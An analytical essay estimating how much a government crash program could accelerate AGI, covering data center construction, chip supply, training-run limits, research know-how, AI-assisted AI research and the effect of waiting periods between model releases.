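Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, says it built its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days in 2024. It moved into a disused factory instead of constructing a building. According to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*, Colossus relied on mobile generators because the local grid could not supply enough power. The site had the computing power of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024, and twice that by the following February.

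Sites on empty land take longer. Epoch AI, which tracks construction through satellite images and permits, finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center in November 2026, had no computing capacity in February 2025. By October 2025 it had the equivalent of 280,000 H100s, and Epoch AI projected 1.1 million for July 2026.

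The record for computing capacity at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. This estimate rests on only ten record-holders. When Epoch AI varied their sizes and dates to allow for likely errors, most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. The record for power at a single site has grown 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months. The gap suggests that computing per watt improves by about 40 percent a year. A government could help supply the power, but the efficiency gain comes from the companies that design and make the chips.

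Chips are the hardest physical input to speed up. An advanced chip plant takes roughly two to four years to build and equip, and each batch of chips then takes about three months to make. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. A government that ordered new plants in January 2027 might get chips from them in 2029 if construction went quickly.

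China offers some evidence that construction cannot make up for a shortage of good chips. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own chips, and Epoch AI estimates that it has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Chinese companies also spend less on AI than American ones, so chips may not fully explain the gap.

A state can do more to speed up the supply of electricity. Large turbines and transformers can take years to arrive, but officials can approve a permit in days if they want to. The benefit of faster permits depends on how many chips are idle for lack of electricity, and there is none if finished buildings are short of chips instead. If a fifth of all AI chips were idle for lack of electricity, connecting them at once would raise working compute by 25 percent. That equals about three months of growth if the world's stock of chips grows by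 a factor of 2.3 each year.

Much of the next two years' construction would also already be under way when a crash program began. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Two sites with more than three times its capacity should then open around the end of that year. After reviewing every known site that might plausibly become the largest, Epoch AI concluded that the capacity of the largest site is unlikely to grow faster than the current trend through 2028. At the speeds companies now achieve, a campus begun in January 2027 would reach full size between mid-2028 and early 2029. Until then, a government could help mostly by finishing existing projects sooner. If the first of the two larger sites opened six months early, its owner would gain six months, provided that its chips arrived early too.

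### Training runs and experiments

A training run has a minimum length because it consists of many small updates, each starting from the result of the one before. Suppose a run needs 400,000 updates of 20 seconds each, or about 93 days. With twice as many chips sharing the work, an update might take 11 seconds instead of ten, because the chips also have to exchange results, and the run would take 51 days. If the exchange always took at least five seconds, the run would take at least 23 days however many chips it used. In practice, companies with more chips tend to train a larger model instead of finishing the same one sooner. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's comments on the forum LessWrong, outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months.

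Before a run of that size, developers usually train small models and increase the size in steps, checking whether each result matches what the earlier ones predicted. A common measure is pretraining loss, or how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that researchers can use this loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

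Suppose a new design needs trial runs of one, two and four weeks before a full run of 13 weeks, with a week of analysis after each trial. The sequence takes 23 weeks. A developer with enough spare chips could start all four runs on the same day. If the trials went well, the model would be ready after 13 weeks. If they exposed a fault in week five, the developer would discard five weeks of the full run, restart it and finish in week 18, still five weeks sooner than if it had done the runs in sequence.

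Starting the full run before the trial results are in is at-risk investment applied to research, and a state that had pooled the country's chips could do more of it than any company. But developers often use trials to choose the settings for the full run as well as to check them, so a developer who starts without the results has to guess. Some faults also appear only at the largest size, so smaller trials can't reveal them.

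OpenAI's recent history suggests that money cannot always get a developer past a failed step. According to gw, OpenAI could not scale up pretraining for about two years before March 2026, even though it was one of the best-funded companies in the world and had a strong incentive to solve the problem.

The second stage of training, reinforcement learning, may become slower as models take on longer tasks. A model has to attempt a task before the developer can reward it for succeeding. If each attempt takes ten hours and the model needs 200 rounds of practice, each building on the last, the training takes at least 83 days. More chips allow more attempts in each round, but they don't shorten the longest attempt. Developers can reduce this delay by starting with shorter tasks or rewarding partial progress.

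### Know-how

Some research is easier to divide among many people than the search for a brilliant idea. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If this holds for frontier models, much of the gain in efficiency came from finding, cleaning and selecting text, work that a large staff can probably divide. However, their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a 40-millionth of the compute used to train Grok 3, and they did not study reinforcement learning.

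Companies keep much of what they learn to themselves. When METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic, the company removed details that it said "could accelerate other AI developers." A merged national project could share such knowledge immediately, which extra money alone would not make possible.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), gives a possible example of how secrecy slows progress. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic had arrived at the same advance a year later. If so, a merger in 2024 might have saved Anthropic most of a year. The merger would have moved the whole field forward only if the other companies also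 knew things that OpenAI did not.

A merger could destroy know-how too. Brooks saw software teams start over after moving to another laboratory. A researcher may remember why a certain setting ruined a training run but never have written it down, and the government can seize a computer more easily than it can make that researcher stay. The danger is greatest if only a few small teams understand the most important parts of the system, because a few resignations could then delay the project by more time than a new data center would save.

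### Putting numbers into the formula

The speedup formula needs two quantities that nobody has measured for AI: the fraction *f* of the remaining time that a crash program can accelerate, and the factor *s* by which it does so. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of recent progress to compute, which suggests an *f* of one half, though a share of progress is not quite a share of time. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 24 months, the formula gives these savings:

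| Share of the time a crash program can accelerate | 1.5 times faster | 2 times faster | 4 times faster | Instantly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 2 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 4 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 75% | 6 months | 9 months | 13.5 months | 18 months |

For new construction, a factor of 1.5 seems more realistic than 4, because chip production cannot quadruple within two years. With an *f* of one half, that would save four months, for an overall speedup of 1.2. Taking over existing computers could save more, since the earlier estimate that pooling would advance overall progress by about six months corresponds to a factor of 2.

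These savings depend on the rest of the work continuing undisturbed. If vetting, relocation and resignations slowed research by a fifth, the 12 months of research would take 15, and the four-month saving would shrink to one month. A slowdown of a quarter would eliminate it. A national project would therefore need to treat researchers carefully, even if most of its budget went to hardware.

The largest savings in the table require crash methods to work on research as well as on hardware. In the older programs, speeding up research would have meant finding many more first-rate scientists, but AI companies may have another way to speed it up.

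### AI that does AI research

An AI model can write code, run tests and analyze results for its successor, whereas an atomic bomb could not help design the next one. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how much its researchers rely on coding agents. The heaviest users had bills of up to $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

The same figures show that this helps unevenly. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter Grendel1209 (2026) notes that the use of coding agents at OpenAI had grown about tenfold since July and that the code each contributor changed had risen similarly, but that the number of experiments per researcher had almost leveled off. Researchers may have lacked the chips to run more experiments, in which case a state could help by supplying them. They may also have run out of time to design experiments and interpret the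 results, which more chips would not fix. Or each experiment may have become larger.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. She uses this to estimate how much AI sped up the researchers. Part of the progress comes from training compute, which did not grow any faster, so she infers that better methods came perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this range to between two and three times to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and its causes.

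Finding better methods takes both labor, *L*, and compute for experiments, *C*. Cotra assumes that they matter about equally:

pace of discovery ∝ √(*L* × *C*)

With the same compute, doubling the pace takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra then raises her estimate to about ten times because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at 12. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched this by hiring any number of people, since ten people do not do ten times as much useful work in an hour as one. She compares the effect of AI to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, which would avoid the extra training and coordination behind Brooks's law.

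Others doubt that AI caused the acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic was catching up with a training method that OpenAI already had. OpenAI's doubling came in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. Grendel1209 adds that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so a large effect at one company should appear at the other, and the flat number of experiments suggests that it hasn't. METR's investigators saw much more evidence than either critic, but Anthropic removed their reasons for crediting AI from the published report, so outsiders cannot evaluate them.

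Pretraining results have set off a similar argument. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzed 13 models that OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. From 2022 until early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

AI research assistants may have caused the rapid fall. gw proposes instead that OpenAI solved its pretraining problems around March 2026, applied two years' worth of ordinary human research at once, and had plenty of unused computing power for scaling up. If gw is right, the rapid fall should slow as the backlog of research runs out, whereas an effect of AI assistance should last or grow. A few months of data are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure because, as Kaplan notes,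 it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

The evidence that AI makes researchers faster at many tasks is stronger than the evidence that it has doubled the pace of progress. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls the best agents' poor performance on open-ended research an unresolved bottleneck, but leaves open whether it is on the critical path to self-improving AI. It also notes that people did not realize how important energy infrastructure would be until companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. Crash-program planners could easily spend heavily on one bottleneck just as the next became more important.

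### More compute for AI researchers

If AI does a large part of the research, pooling the country's compute becomes more valuable because the chips can run AI researchers as well as experiments. By Cotra's formula, five times the experiment compute with the same labor makes discovery 2.2 (√5) times as fast. If the extra chips also multiplied useful labor by five, discovery would go five times as fast. The actual speedup is probably in between, since five times as many AI researchers would duplicate some of one another's work. If useful labor grew only by a factor of √5, discovery would go 3.3 times as fast.

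This argument for mobilization is stronger than any from the atomic bomb program or Apollo, where officials could not substitute machinery for physicists or engineers. It applies fully only while a lack of compute is holding research back.

However, AI researchers also shorten the time that AGI would take without a crash program, which leaves less time to save. Suppose they cut it from 24 months to 12. Half of those 12 months goes to training runs and other steps that more compute cannot shorten, and the other half can go 3.3 times as fast. The project then takes 7.8 months. This is a speedup of 1.5, but it saves about four months, the same as in the slower case, where the speedup was only 1.2.

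Political delay matters more on a 12-month schedule than on a 24-month one. If Congress, the courts and the companies took six months to settle a merger, only six months of the shorter schedule would remain, and the program would save two months instead of four. On the longer schedule, the same delay would reduce the saving from four months to three. These figures leave out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which would slow both the companies and the state.

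Mobilization is therefore most useful if AI can do much of the research but companies lack the compute to run it, and if AGI is far enough away that the government has time to organize. It is less necessary if AI already speeds up each company's work enough to reach AGI within a year or so. If AI cannot do open-ended research, extra chips will mostly be used to write more code and run more routine tests.

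### Six weeks on one training run

In late 2026 Anthropic did the opposite of a crash program by delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh 2026, in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*). The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used its model of AI progress to estimate that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

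In this model, the six-week wait delays the finish date by only about 5 to 7 percent of its length, or two to three days. Anthropic's other research continues during the wait, and its researchers can still use their current models. The chips set aside for the run can presumably do other work until it starts.

The estimate suggests that finishing a single pretraining run six weeks early would save very little time. In a simple critical path diagram, shortening a step never saves more time than lengthening it by the same amount would add. If a test stand is due four months before its rocket engine, finishing it six months late delays the tests by two months, but finishing it early saves no time. AI development is more complicated than such a diagram, so two to three days is only a rough limit on the time that could be saved.

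A whole crash program could save more than a few days. The estimate covers one run at one company, with research continuing alongside it. A national project would try to speed up many steps at once and keep doing so from one model to the next.

Repeated changes have much larger effects in the same group's modeling. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model for AI research. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's latest model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would delay it by 37 days.

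A wait before each new AI model thus delays superintelligence by more than twice the length of the wait, while postponing a single training run delays it by only a small fraction of the postponement. These are medians from one group's model, with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a government in a hurry should care less about any one giant training run than about how soon each AI model can start helping to build the next. Companies already have a strong reason to use new models quickly. If the law required a 60-day wait before each new model, a crash program could gain about four months by ignoring it, but would lose the time the wait allows for checking whether each model is safe.
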